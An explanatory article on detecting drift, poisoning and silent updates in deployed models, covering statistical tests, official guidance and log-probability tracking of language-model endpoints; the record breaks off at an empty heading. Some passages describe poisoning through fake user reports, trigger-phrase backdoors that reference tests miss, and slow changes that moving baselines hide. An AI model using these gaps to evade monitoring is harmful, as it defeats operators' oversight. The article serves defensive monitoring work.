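# Testing deployed AI models for drift and poisoning, and the integrity of the reference data they are compared with

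## What is tested after deployment, and against what?

Post-deployment testing of an AI model means running tests on a model that people already use and comparing the results with earlier ones. Developers commonly test a model before release, but those results describe the model as it was then, on the data the developers had. Afterwards, a company may train the model further, an attacker may tamper with it, a provider may move it to different machines, and users may start sending it kinds of input that nobody tested. Operators therefore repeat a set of behavioural tests, which record what the model does with given inputs. The baseline is the earlier result or recorded behaviour with which they compare a later test.

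Suppose an email company runs a spam filter that scores each incoming message between 0 and 1 and moves those scoring above 0.5 to the spam folder. Users report spam that reached their inbox and move legitimate mail out of the spam folder. Every Sunday the company retrains the filter on that week's reports. This is continual learning, which means updating a deployed model with data collected while it is in use. *Machine learning principles*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), applies the term to any model whose behaviour depends on data from its own operation, whether or not the operator thinks of it as learning.

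The company also keeps 2,000 older messages, half of them spam, that its staff sorted by hand. These messages and their answer key form its reference dataset, the fixed set on which it repeatedly tests the filter. The answer key is the list of answers recorded as correct, here the staff's verdicts. On its first day in service, the filter sorted 1,940 messages correctly, and this 97% accuracy is the baseline. Every Monday the company tests the newly retrained filter on the same messages. Staff also label a small random sample of the week's real mail to measure the filter's accuracy on live mail. The two accuracy figures do not always rise and fall together, which helps to separate the possible causes of a change.

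### Why a result changes

Data drift is a change in the inputs a deployed model receives. For example, spammers might switch from text to pictures of text, which the filter handles badly. Its accuracy on live mail would fall, but it would still score 97% on the reference dataset because the 2,000 old messages contain no such pictures.

Under concept drift, the correct answer can change while the messages stay the same. For example, users who once wanted a shop's weekly offers may come to regard the same offers as junk. An unchanged filter again scores 97% on the reference dataset, but the dataset's labels are now out of date. When the company next retrains the filter on user reports, it starts to divert the offers. Its score then drops even though it now does what users want, because the dataset still labels the offers as legitimate.

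Fine-tuning drift is an unintended change in behaviour caused by further training. For example, a spam filter retrained after a week of forged bank notices may start diverting genuine ones too. The NCSC warns that retraining can shift the boundary between a model's possible answers, so that old and possibly correct behaviour disappears. It adds that the results may differ most at the edges of what the old model did well. For a spam filter, those edges are probably the messages that score close to 0.5.

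Poisoning means deliberately manipulating training data, or the model itself, to change what the model does. A spammer with a few hundred email accounts could move his own spam out of the spam folder every week, and the company would then train the filter on those choices. Some attackers plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase in the subject line. If none of the 2,000 reference messages contains the phrase, the filter may sort them as before.

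The hardware and software around the model can also change. The company might move the filter to new processors, or update the program that strips formatting from a message before the filter scores it. A message that used to score 0.49 may then score 0.51, even though the filter's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are the same. A customer who rents a language model over the internet would find such a change harder to notice than the email company would, because the customer reaches the model only through an endpoint, the address at which a provider serves a particular model, and cannot tell from a changed answer alone whether the provider altered the model or only the servers.

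| Cause | What changes | Has the model itself changed? | Where the change can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data drift | The messages that arrive | No | Accuracy on live mail |
| Concept drift | The correct answer for a given message | No | Accuracy on live mail |
| Fine-tuning drift | The filter's parameters, as a side effect of retraining | Yes | Both figures, if the test messages touch the altered behaviour |
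| Poisoning | The filter's parameters, through someone's intent | Yes, once the company has trained on the bad reports | Both figures, though a backdoor may show in neither |
| New serving software or hardware | The machinery that runs the filter | No, though its outputs may differ | Both figures |

When a company retrains its spam filter weekly, these causes overlap. New kinds of spam lead to new kinds of reports, and the company trains on those reports, so a change in the mail changes the model within a week.

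Official documents use "drift" more loosely than the table does. *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet by the US National Security Agency and American, Australian, New Zealand and British partner agencies, lists both new kinds of input and a changed relation between inputs and outputs among the causes of data drift, though many researchers would call the latter concept drift. The NCSC uses the word both for a model that new training data have pulled outside its original operating criteria and for one that degrades because the data around it have changed. An operator who hears that a filter "has drifted" therefore cannot tell from the word alone whether the filter itself has changed.

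### What a baseline consists of

The 97% figure depends on the test inputs, the answer key, the program or person that does the scoring, the run settings, and the outputs that the company stored from earlier runs. If any of these changes or is wrong, the comparison shifts even if the filter has not changed.

The test messages may age until they no longer resemble the mail the filter receives. They may also leak into the training data. If users report one of the 2,000 messages, the company trains the filter on it, and the score can rise without any improvement on other mail. Researchers call this contamination, meaning that a model's training data contains test items or their answers. The NSA sheet gives the standard precaution of keeping training, development and evaluation data free of overlap.

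The answer key can be wrong from the start. If staff mislabelled 40 of the 2,000 messages, a filter that sorted every message correctly would score 98%, and one that reproduced the staff's mistakes would score 100%.

Scoring a spam filter is simple because a program only has to compare two labels. A language model's free-text answer needs a grader, either a person or a second language model, and if someone updates the grader, identical answers can receive different marks. Changing the settings can also change the scores. The main setting for the spam filter is its cut-off of 0.5, while a language model's settings include the instructions that accompany each input and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is.

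Stored outputs are the easiest part for operators to neglect, because the headline score does not seem to depend on them. If the retrained filter gets 50 messages wrong that it used to get right, and 50 right that it used to get wrong, its score is still 97%. Operators can detect those 100 changes only by comparing the new verdicts with the old ones, message by message. Operators of a language model may also be able to store log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words).

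The company must also decide which earlier run to compare with. It can keep one fixed baseline for all later comparisons, or use a moving baseline, which it regularly replaces with recent results or data. A moving baseline can hide a slow decline. A filter that loses 0.2 percentage points a week looks steady compared with the previous week's result, but after a year it is more than ten points below where it started.

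The company can detect changes in the test itself by keeping a frozen control model, an unchanged copy of the original filter, and running it on every test. If that copy no longer scores 97%, the fault is in the test or the machinery, and the company should check those before blaming the retraining.

### What official bodies advise

Retraining can change a model in unintended ways, so the NCSC advises operators to treat a retrained model as a new one and says they may need to test an update as rigorously as the original release. It suggests tracking a model's recorded details and parameters and comparing each update with the original or the previous version, so that the system can call in a person to check when a figure diverges by a given amount. The NCSC doesn't specify that amount, and it says how often to test manually depends on the application and the operator's appetite for risk. It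 also suggests running updated models in parallel, in an isolated environment or with a small group of users, before general release. The email company in the example, which puts its filter into service on Sunday and tests it on Monday, would under this advice test the filter first.

The NSA and its partners are more definite about timing, calling verification and validation necessary each time new data or user feedback enters the model. For the spam filter, that means 52 rounds a year. They want operators to protect the new data to the same standard as the original training data. They also recommend cryptographic hashes and signatures for datasets, and they consider gradual change more likely to indicate drift and abrupt change more likely to indicate an attack.

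These agencies also recommend retraining. The NSA sheet describes the loss of accuracy from data drift as natural and expected, and advises operators to update their models regularly. Retraining is the usual remedy for drift in the world, but it can also introduce fine-tuning drift and poisoned reports. The NCSC acknowledges that continual learning can help to keep a system secure but also lets possibly untrusted people change how the model behaves.

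The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. For organisations that adopt it, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement. The code recommends that system operators and developers keep measuring a model's performance and watch for sudden or gradual changes in its behaviour that might weaken security. It also recommends that operators analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour, such as data drift or poisoning, and that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. It requires everyone who handles test data to protect them against unauthorised access. An organisation could therefore meet the code's requirements even if it seldom used its protected reference data to check for change.

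Much of the code's wording now appears in a European standard, ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2025). The standard requires those who build or run a system to repeat their checks on data whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. The spam filter is revised in this way every Sunday, so the requirement applies to each weekly update.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which do not include ordinary spam filters, to design them for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life (Article 15), and to collect and analyse data on their performance for as long as they are in use (Article 72). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 15. A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and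 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 72 was not postponed, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the article's monitoring duty as applicable to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026.

### What practitioners say they lack

All this advice assumes a baseline worth comparing with. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) found that practitioners often doubt they have one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the study in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for federal staff, one for invited outside experts, and a larger one with 157 attendees. The team also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team did the same with extracts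 from the papers, separating "gaps" (matters that receive too little attention) from "barriers" (known obstacles).

Participants pointed to a gap in baselines and thresholds. One asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and others wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. A threshold is hard to choose because lowering it raises the false alarm rate, the probability that a test reports a change when there is none, while raising it reduces power, the probability that the test detects a change of a given size.

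Detecting drift and obtaining good ground-truth data (inputs with established correct answers) emerged as barriers. Participants asked how to detect when a model becomes stale, and one of the reviewed papers describes correct labels after deployment as often late, costly or impossible to get. Another participant asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects the monitoring of drift. The same question applies to the spam filter, because every correction the company makes on Sunday changes what it measures on Monday.

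Rao and colleagues also separate functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system still works as intended, from operational monitoring of its infrastructure. The division is sensible, but if one team watches the filter's accuracy and another watches its servers, they might not connect a run of odd verdicts with a change of processors the week before.

The study is a record of opinion, based on the workshop hosts' notes rather than recordings. Nobody measured how many deployed models lack a baseline or how often a drift detector fails. It is decent evidence that practitioners have no agreed method, and the complaint about ground truth is plausible for spam filters. User reports are an unreliable source of correct labels because users who never open the spam folder don't report legitimate mail that was put there by mistake, and spammers file reports too. The company has also already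 trained the filter on those reports, so a test against them would largely measure how well the filter reproduces its own training data. Staff therefore label a sample by hand, which is expensive, so the sample is small. If they label 200 messages a week, one mistake by the filter changes its measured accuracy on live mail by half a percentage point.

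## How does a repeated test decide that a model has changed?

A retrained spam filter may score lower than its predecessor because it has become worse in general, or because retraining changed its verdicts on a few borderline messages that happen to be in the test. A statistical test calculates how often chance alone would produce a drop that large, and reports a change only if that would be rare.

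Suppose the email company adds a harder reference dataset of 1,000 messages that are difficult to classify as spam or legitimate mail. Staff finalize the messages and the answer key before the first run. Last month's filter sorted 900 messages correctly. The current filter, run on the same messages with the same settings, sorts 880 correctly. Staff then compare the two sets of verdicts message by message.

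| | Right now | Wrong now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right last month | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Wrong last month | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

Both versions were right on 850 messages and wrong on 70, so those 920 messages contribute nothing to the fall. The evidence lies in the other 80. If the two versions were equally accurate, each of the 80 would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, and the split would be close to 40 and 40. The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test of this split in 1947. With b for the messages that went from right to wrong and c for those that went from wrong to right, it gives

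z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (50 − 30) / √80 = 2.24

Here z is the observed difference divided by its standard error, the typical size of a difference that arises by chance. The company chooses a threshold for z before looking at the results. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.96 to detect a change in either direction (a two-sided test) and 1.645 to detect only a decline (a one-sided test). The value of z exceeds both thresholds, so the difference counts as a change.

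If staff had kept only the totals, they would have to use an unpaired test, which treats the two runs as separate samples of messages:

z = (0.90 − 0.88) / √(2 × 0.89 × 0.11 / 1,000) = 1.43

This is below both thresholds, so the difference between the same two scores now looks like noise. The unpaired formula allows for one month's messages being harder than the other's. Here the messages are the same in both months, so that allowance makes the standard error too large.

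Some versions of the paired test are slightly more cautious. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses one that subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c, then squares the statistic. For the spam filter this gives 4.51, which is above the threshold of 3.84, so the conclusion is the same.

### How many items a test needs

Power depends heavily on the number of test items. Select Statistics, a British consultancy, gives the usual formula for the number n that each run needs when the runs are unpaired:

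n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies before and after, z_α is the threshold, and z_β sets the power (0.84 for 80%). To detect a fall from 90% to 88% with a one-sided test at 5%, the company needs about 3,000 messages per run. Smaller changes require many more messages because the formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a fall from 90% to 89% takes nearly 12,000.

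Pairing reduces the number. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, derive the power of the paired test from the fall in accuracy, δ, and the flip probability, p, which is the share of items whose result changes in either direction. Solving their formula for the number of items gives

n = (z_α + z_β)² × p / δ²

In the example, with 8% of results changing and a two-point fall, the company needs about 1,240 messages. If only 4% changed, it would need about 620. The company cannot know this percentage until it has compared the two versions, so it has to guess from earlier updates. At 8%, its 1,000 messages give a power of about 72% with pairing and 41% without, so even the paired test would miss a real two-point fall more than a quarter of the time.

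Kübler and colleagues, who work at Amazon, tried the paired test on language models whose servers or number formats they had changed. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the same 25,282 questions twice. Although nobody had altered the model, 1.3% of the results flipped between right and wrong. With different software or processors, up to 2.8% flipped. The flips came from rounding, since a computer that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different total. They went both ways in nearly equal numbers, and the test correctly reported no decline.

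The team also tested compressed versions, which store numbers with fewer bits to save memory. One compressed version of the small model lost 0.79 percentage points of accuracy, a fall that chance would produce about twice in 100,000 tries. On a larger Llama model, the test detected a fall of only 0.29 points. Earlier work used a rule of thumb that treats falls of up to two points as negligible, which would have missed both. Counting flips would also have misled the team, because another compressed version of the small model changed almost as many results as the first (8.7%, against 9.0%) but lost no accuracy.

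Since only flips carry information, Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out items that are unlikely to flip. They ran the small Llama model ten times on 12,032 exam questions, with some randomness switched on, and found 5,604 on which the result never changed. A test without those questions still caught 86% and 89% of the flips in two compressed versions of the model. Leaving out such items saves money when an operator tests many similar updates, but it is riskier for a filter that learns from user reports. The company would drop genuine bank notices that the filter has always sorted correctly, and a bad week of training could make the filter fail on them.

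### What repetition does to the false alarm rate

A test with a 5% false alarm rate raises one false alarm in every 20 tests on average. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from a vendor of statistics software, gives the average wait for a false alarm as 1/α tests, where α is the false alarm rate. A company that tests daily can expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05), and a company that tests weekly can expect between two and three.

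This arithmetic assumes that each test involves new random variation, for example from a fresh sample of live mail. An unchanged spam filter on unchanged machines gives the same verdicts on the same reference messages every day, so repeating that test adds no false alarms. Weekly retraining does add random variation. The comparisons also share a baseline, so if the first version happened to do unusually well on the reference messages, every later version will look slightly worse than it is.

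The company could raise its threshold to three standard errors in either direction. SigmaXL's guide gives the average wait for a false alarm at that threshold as 370 tests, or about a year of daily testing. But the fall from 900 to 880 would not trigger an alarm, because its z is only 2.24.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, makes better use of repeated results by adding up small deviations over time. Take the 200 live messages that staff label each week. A filter with a 3% error rate makes six mistakes among them on average. Each week the company calculates

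S_new = max(0, S_old + mistakes − 6 − 1.2)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds 12. The 1.2 is an allowance that stops ordinary fluctuations from building up, and the sum returns to zero whenever it would turn negative. Both numbers follow the default settings that SigmaXL gives, an allowance of half a standard deviation and a limit of five, since the standard deviation here is about 2.4 mistakes.

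If the error rate rises to 4.2%, the filter makes 8.4 mistakes a week on average. The sum then grows by about 1.2 a week and reaches the limit after roughly ten weeks. A rule that raised an alarm only when a single week was more than three standard deviations above normal would need 14 mistakes in that week. At the new error rate, that happens in about one week in 23. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, another software guide, recommends the cumulative-sum method for small shifts and gradual drift. SAS advises choosing the allowance and the limit so that the average wait for an alarm is long while the process is on target and short once it has shifted.

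The Page-Hinkley test also accumulates deviations, but it measures them from the running average of past results instead of a fixed target, so the operator does not have to set a target in advance. *Detecting Domain Shifts in Myoelectric Activations* (2025) describes it as suited to sustained, gradual deviations. However, the running average moves with the results, so it can hide a slow decline, whether natural or caused by a patient attacker.

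### When the total stays the same

McNemar's z is zero for the retrained filter that got 50 old messages newly wrong and 50 newly right, because the paired test measures only whether accuracy has changed.

The disagreement rate measures the change itself. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define it for two consecutive versions of a system as

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_t+1(x)]

where x is a random input and g_t(x) is the outcome that version t produces for it. For the 1,000 hard messages, D is 8%. With only two possible verdicts, every disagreement is also a flip between right and wrong. With three or more, D can be larger than the flip probability, because one wrong answer can replace another.

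Abbas and colleagues are writing about language-model systems, whose outcomes include answering, declining to answer or passing the request to a person. They warn that a disagreement is not necessarily a failure, since the update may have fixed something. D also misses changes in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same, so they recommend scoring correctness as well. Operators can track finer changes in a language model through its log probabilities. They also need to know how much D varies when nothing has changed. D may not be zero even then, as the 1.3% of flips in the Amazon team's repeat run shows.

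D is easy to measure on live mail because it needs no answer key. The company could run last month's filter and the current one on 100,000 messages from the past week. If they disagree on 8,000, staff can label a random 200 of those and count how often each version was right. The filter has only two possible verdicts, so exactly one version is right on each of these messages, and all 200 labels help show which is better. If the old filter is right 125 times and the new one 75 times, z is 3.5. If staff instead labelled 1,000 random messages, they would find only about 80 disagreements, and a split in the same proportion, 50 to 30, would be weaker evidence.

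A stable total can also hide a decline in one kind of message. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 test messages are bank notices. The filter sorted 95 of them correctly last month and 80 now, while its score on the other 900 messages has risen from 805 to 820. The total is 900 both times, but the filter now gets four times as many bank notices wrong. Abbas and colleagues point out that a system can similarly stay within its failure limits on average while one group of users suffers far more failures. They therefore want such limits to hold for each affected group separately.

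Kübler and colleagues' data show that an overall score can hide a fall on one set of questions. When they stored the small Llama model's parameters in 8 bits instead of 16, accuracy over all six sets of questions fell by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21, meaning that equally good models would show a fall at least this large 21% of the time). But accuracy on one of the six sets fell by an amount that was hard to attribute to chance, even after correcting for having picked the worst of the six (p = 0.014).

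Without that correction, a company that tests 20 kinds of message separately at 5% will get one false alarm per round on average. The Amazon team handles this by simulation. For each set of questions, it replaces the observed flips with the same number of simulated coin tosses and calculates z, then records the largest z across the sets. It repeats this many times to see how often chance produces a largest z at least as high as the one observed. This test is more likely to detect damage confined to one subject, while a single test on the combined data is more likely to detect damage spread across all of them.

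### When the correct answers come late or never

The tests above that measure accuracy need correct labels, and so do the best-known drift detectors for live data. DDM, the Drift Detection Method that João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, tracks a model's error rate since monitoring began and compares it with the lowest value it has reached. The warning level is about two standard deviations above that minimum, and the drift level is about three above it. According to *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026), the system starts storing data for a possible update at the warning level and replaces the model at the drift level.

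A long history slows DDM down. If the error rate rises to 5% after 10,000 labelled messages at 3%, it takes roughly 2,100 more messages for the overall error rate to reach the drift level. At 200 labels a week, that is more than ten weeks.

ADWIN, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, avoids this by discarding old results. It keeps a window of recent results and repeatedly splits it into an older and a newer part. If the average error in the two parts differs by more than chance would explain, ADWIN reports drift and drops the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing, which lets ADWIN detect smaller changes.

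Neither method can raise an alarm before the labels arrive. A lender, for example, may have to wait two years to learn whether its model was right to approve a two-year loan. In such cases, operators can compare the model's inputs or outputs with earlier ones using a two-sample test, which estimates whether two sets of data could have come from the same source.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares old and new values of a single number, such as the filter's spam score. For every possible score, it compares the share of old messages at or below that score with the share of new ones, and takes the largest gap. If 60% of messages used to score below 0.1 and only 48% do now, the gap is at least 12 points.

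Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares inputs with many features at once. The operator picks a similarity function, called a kernel, that is close to 1 for two messages with nearly the same features and close to 0 for very different ones. Then

MMD² = (average similarity between two old messages) + (average similarity between two new messages) − 2 × (average similarity between an old and a new message)

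If old and new messages come from the same source, the three terms roughly cancel. Otherwise, messages resemble their own group more than the other, and the result is positive. To check whether the result is larger than chance would produce, the operator pools all the messages, splits them at random into two groups many times, and recalculates MMD for each split. A value that only 1% of the random splits reach is good evidence of a shift. *Distribution Shift*, from the documentation of the DataEval software library, notes that the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of samples, which makes MMD slow for large batches.

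In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) made an early and influential comparison of such tests. They took two standard image collections, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), and altered the test images in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating the pictures or removing part of one class. They also varied the strength of the alteration and the share of images affected, and gave the tests between 10 and 10,000 images. Direct comparisons of raw images tend to work poorly because each image contains so many numbers, so they tried several ways of condensing the images first. They then compared the condensed images using either MMD or a separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each remaining number.

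The best method overall took the probabilities that an ordinary image classifier assigned to the ten classes and ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each. It detected 47% of the shifts with 100 images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. With 100 images, it detected 82% of the large alterations but only 14% of the small ones, and even with 10,000 it detected only 54% of the small ones. MMD did no better overall, detecting at best 61% of the shifts with 1,000 images. These results are encouraging for the email company because its filter already produces a score for every message, and the company could monitor those scores with almost no extra work. But all ten alterations were artificial, and Rabanser and colleagues say that they do not offer the method as a defence against deliberate attacks.

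### Why a shift in inputs need not reduce accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues also found shifts that did no harm. One experiment used photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. The classifier's original data showed the objects from one side, at angles from 0 to 175 degrees, and the new data showed them from the other side. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. They also found a significant shift between the original training and test images of MNIST, which supposedly form a random split, with the sixes in the training set leaning slightly to the right.

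A model's accuracy is an average over the kinds of input it receives, weighted by how common each kind is. During a football World Cup, the email company's users may get far more newsletters about football. A two-sample test would report a shift, but the filter's accuracy would stay the same if it sorts football newsletters as well as other mail, and rise if it sorts them better. Concept drift can lower accuracy without changing the inputs. When users turn against a shop's weekly offers, the filter becomes less accurate, but a test on inputs would not detect this because the emails are the same.

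Larger samples do not solve the problem, because with enough data a test will detect differences too small to matter. DataEval limits this in one of its detectors by treating any batch of more than 75 items as if it held 75. Another of its detectors tracks the model's uncertainty about its predictions, so a change in lighting that leaves the predictions confident raises no alarm. However, this detector would miss cases where the model is confident but wrong, such as a spam filter that confidently passes spam sent as pictures.

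Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking whether a shift is harmful by labelling a small number of inputs. The operator trains a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, picks out those it most confidently identifies as new, and has people label them. If the model does badly on these, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this meant labelling between one in a thousand and one in a hundred of the samples. The email company could use some of its 200 weekly labels this way, but it would have to leave those messages out of its estimate of overall accuracy because they were chosen for being unlike the old ones.

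### How well drift detectors work

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets. Nobody knows exactly when real data drift, so they shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift and then introduced one change at a known, randomly chosen point. They repeated this 50 times for each dataset and type of change. An alarm counted as correct only if it came soon enough after the change. The table gives the average rank of some detectors for sudden changes, where 1 is best and 14 is worst.

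| Detector | What it monitors | Input features reordered | Some inputs filtered out | One class becomes rarer | Correct label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | Errors | 2.7 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| STEPD | Errors | 3.7 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| ADWIN | Errors | 7.6 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| CUSUM | Errors | 11.9 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 9.2 |
| DDM | Errors | 11.4 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| Page-Hinkley | Errors | 12.9 | 13.1 | 11.6 | 10.1 |
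| ABCD(X) | Inputs only | 1.0 | 12.7 | 13.1 | 13.1 |

SEED and STEPD, which compare recent errors with earlier ones, did well throughout. ABCD(X), which monitors only inputs, ranked first when the input features swapped places and, as one would expect, near the bottom when the correct label changed. Most detectors did worse when the change was gradual. The experiment also favoured detectors that monitor errors, because it supplied the correct label immediately after every prediction, whereas the email company gets reliable labels for only 200 messages a week.

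Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) got a different order in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* when they ran ten detectors on 16 datasets with default settings. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN found the largest share of the changes, and did so quickly, but was prone to false alarms. Page-Hinkley, near the bottom in Cerqueira and colleagues' ranking, was slow but raised few false alarms and had a competitive overall score.

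Part of the disagreement comes from the model whose errors the detectors monitor. Iovine and colleagues ran three detectors on the same artificial data and gave higher scores to those that went longer between false alarms, found more of the changes and found them sooner. DDM came first with 29.6 when a simple probabilistic classifier made the predictions, but last with 1.1 when a decision tree made them, in which case CUSUM came first with 40.4. A published ranking is therefore weak evidence of how a detector would perform on a particular company's spam filter.

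The company can instead run the experiment on its own data. It could take a year of hand-labelled mail, change the correct label for shop offers from a random date, and measure how long each detector takes to raise an alarm and how many false alarms come first. It also has to decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) criticises the common assumption that a model should be retrained whenever a detector reports drift. If spammers' false reports caused the extra errors, the company would do better to restore an earlier version of the filter.

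## How are silent updates and fine-tuning effects found in language models?

Suppose the email company sends every message that its own filter scores close to 0.5 to a language model rented from a provider. The model answers "spam" or "legitimate" and explains its verdict in a sentence. The company pays for a particular model by name, but the provider can compress that model, train it further or replace it behind the same endpoint without telling anyone. The company could send its 1,000 hard messages to the endpoint every week and run a paired test on the verdicts, but it would pay for every run, and a small change to the model might flip only a few verdicts. Researchers have developed more sensitive tests, several of them much cheaper, that look for any change in what a model writes and need no answer key.

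### Model equality testing

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so its answers to the same question can differ even when the model has not changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore introduces a method that compares samples of answers rather than single answers. The user collects answers to the same prompts from two endpoints, or from one endpoint on two dates, and tests whether both samples could have come from the same distribution.

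The test is a form of maximum mean discrepancy with a similarity measure suited to text. The measure compares only answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where their tokens match. If each word is one token, "This message is spam" and "This message looks legitimate" match at two positions. The user can compare the result with those from random splits of the pooled answers, as before, or with those from pairs of samples from a trusted copy of the model.

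Gao and colleagues tried this on 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages. The models continued each extract ten times, for up to 50 tokens. The researchers altered five open models by storing their parameters with fewer bits or by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that lets a provider recognise its own text. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples. After 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia extracts.

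An audit in the summer of 2024 tested 31 commercial endpoints at nine companies, each supposedly serving one of four Llama models. An endpoint was flagged only if its answers differed from those of Meta's published model at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and 11 were. Answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. The paper discloses that Liang, one of its authors, co-founded Together.ai, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed. The code and a million model answers are public, so others can check the analysis.

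### Tracking log probabilities

Each equality test uses tens of thousands of tokens, which is expensive for a user monitoring many endpoints every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reduced the prompt to the single letter "x" and the answer to one token. Some providers return log probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely first tokens, and these log probabilities hold far more information than the chosen token.

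The numbers vary slightly even when the model stays the same, because a server processes several users' requests together and the mix affects the rounding. The team therefore treats each log probability as a random quantity and compares averages. The procedure has four steps:

1. Send "x" ten times before and ten times after the suspected change, and record the log probabilities of the possible first tokens.
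2. If a token is missing from one of the returned lists, give it the lowest log probability in that list, since its true value cannot be higher.
3. Average each token's log probability within each group of ten, and take the mean absolute distance between the two sets of averages.
4. Shuffle the 20 responses between the groups many times, and count how often a random split gives a distance at least as large.

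The distance in the third step is

S = (1/n) × Σ |a_i − b_i|

where n is the number of tokens and a_i and b_i are the average log probabilities of token i before and after. Suppose there are three tokens, with averages of −0.40, −1.60 and −3.00 before and −0.55, −1.45 and −3.30 after. The differences are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.30, so S is 0.20. If only 1% of the random splits reach 0.20, the p-value is 0.01.

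One token of output can be enough to detect a change because fine-tuning and compression usually alter parameters throughout the model, and most of those parameters affect every answer. Longer prompts helped very little. A 33-token prompt improved detection by about one percentage point over the one-letter prompt "x".

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They took five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 altered versions of each, 290 in all. They fine-tuned some versions on 1 to 512 ordinary chat exchanges, either by updating all the parameters or by using LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters. In the other versions, they deleted a share of the parameters or added random noise to them.

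Three tests were compared by AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which here is the probability that a test gives a larger distance for an altered model than for an unaltered one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. One test measured how much accuracy changed on each of 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models.

| Test | Prompts | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
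|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 1 | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 100 | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The costs assume that the user sends each prompt once an hour at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The intervals for the first two tests overlap widely, so there is only weak evidence that log probability tracking detects more on average than the algebra questions, but log probability tracking costs over 2,000 times less. Its advantage is clearer for very small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of one parameter in 1,024, while the algebra test needed one in 16 to be deleted and equality testing needed half. None of the tests did well at detecting LoRA fine-tuning. In the smallest model, one step of LoRA changed the parameters about 3,000 times less than one step of full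 fine-tuning.

The team then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers hourly for more than four months. Nobody could tell them when a model had really changed, so they used a strict rule: they compared each run of 24 responses with the next and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with public parameters, which users might expect to stay the same. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

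The team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The 37 changes are therefore probable but not externally confirmed. The true number may be higher, because comparing neighbouring days creates a moving baseline, and a change phased in over several weeks might never trigger the rule.

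Many users can't run this test because it needs log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to dozens of providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned them. Providers can also add restrictions later. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which makes one-token monitoring more expensive.

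### Working without log probabilities

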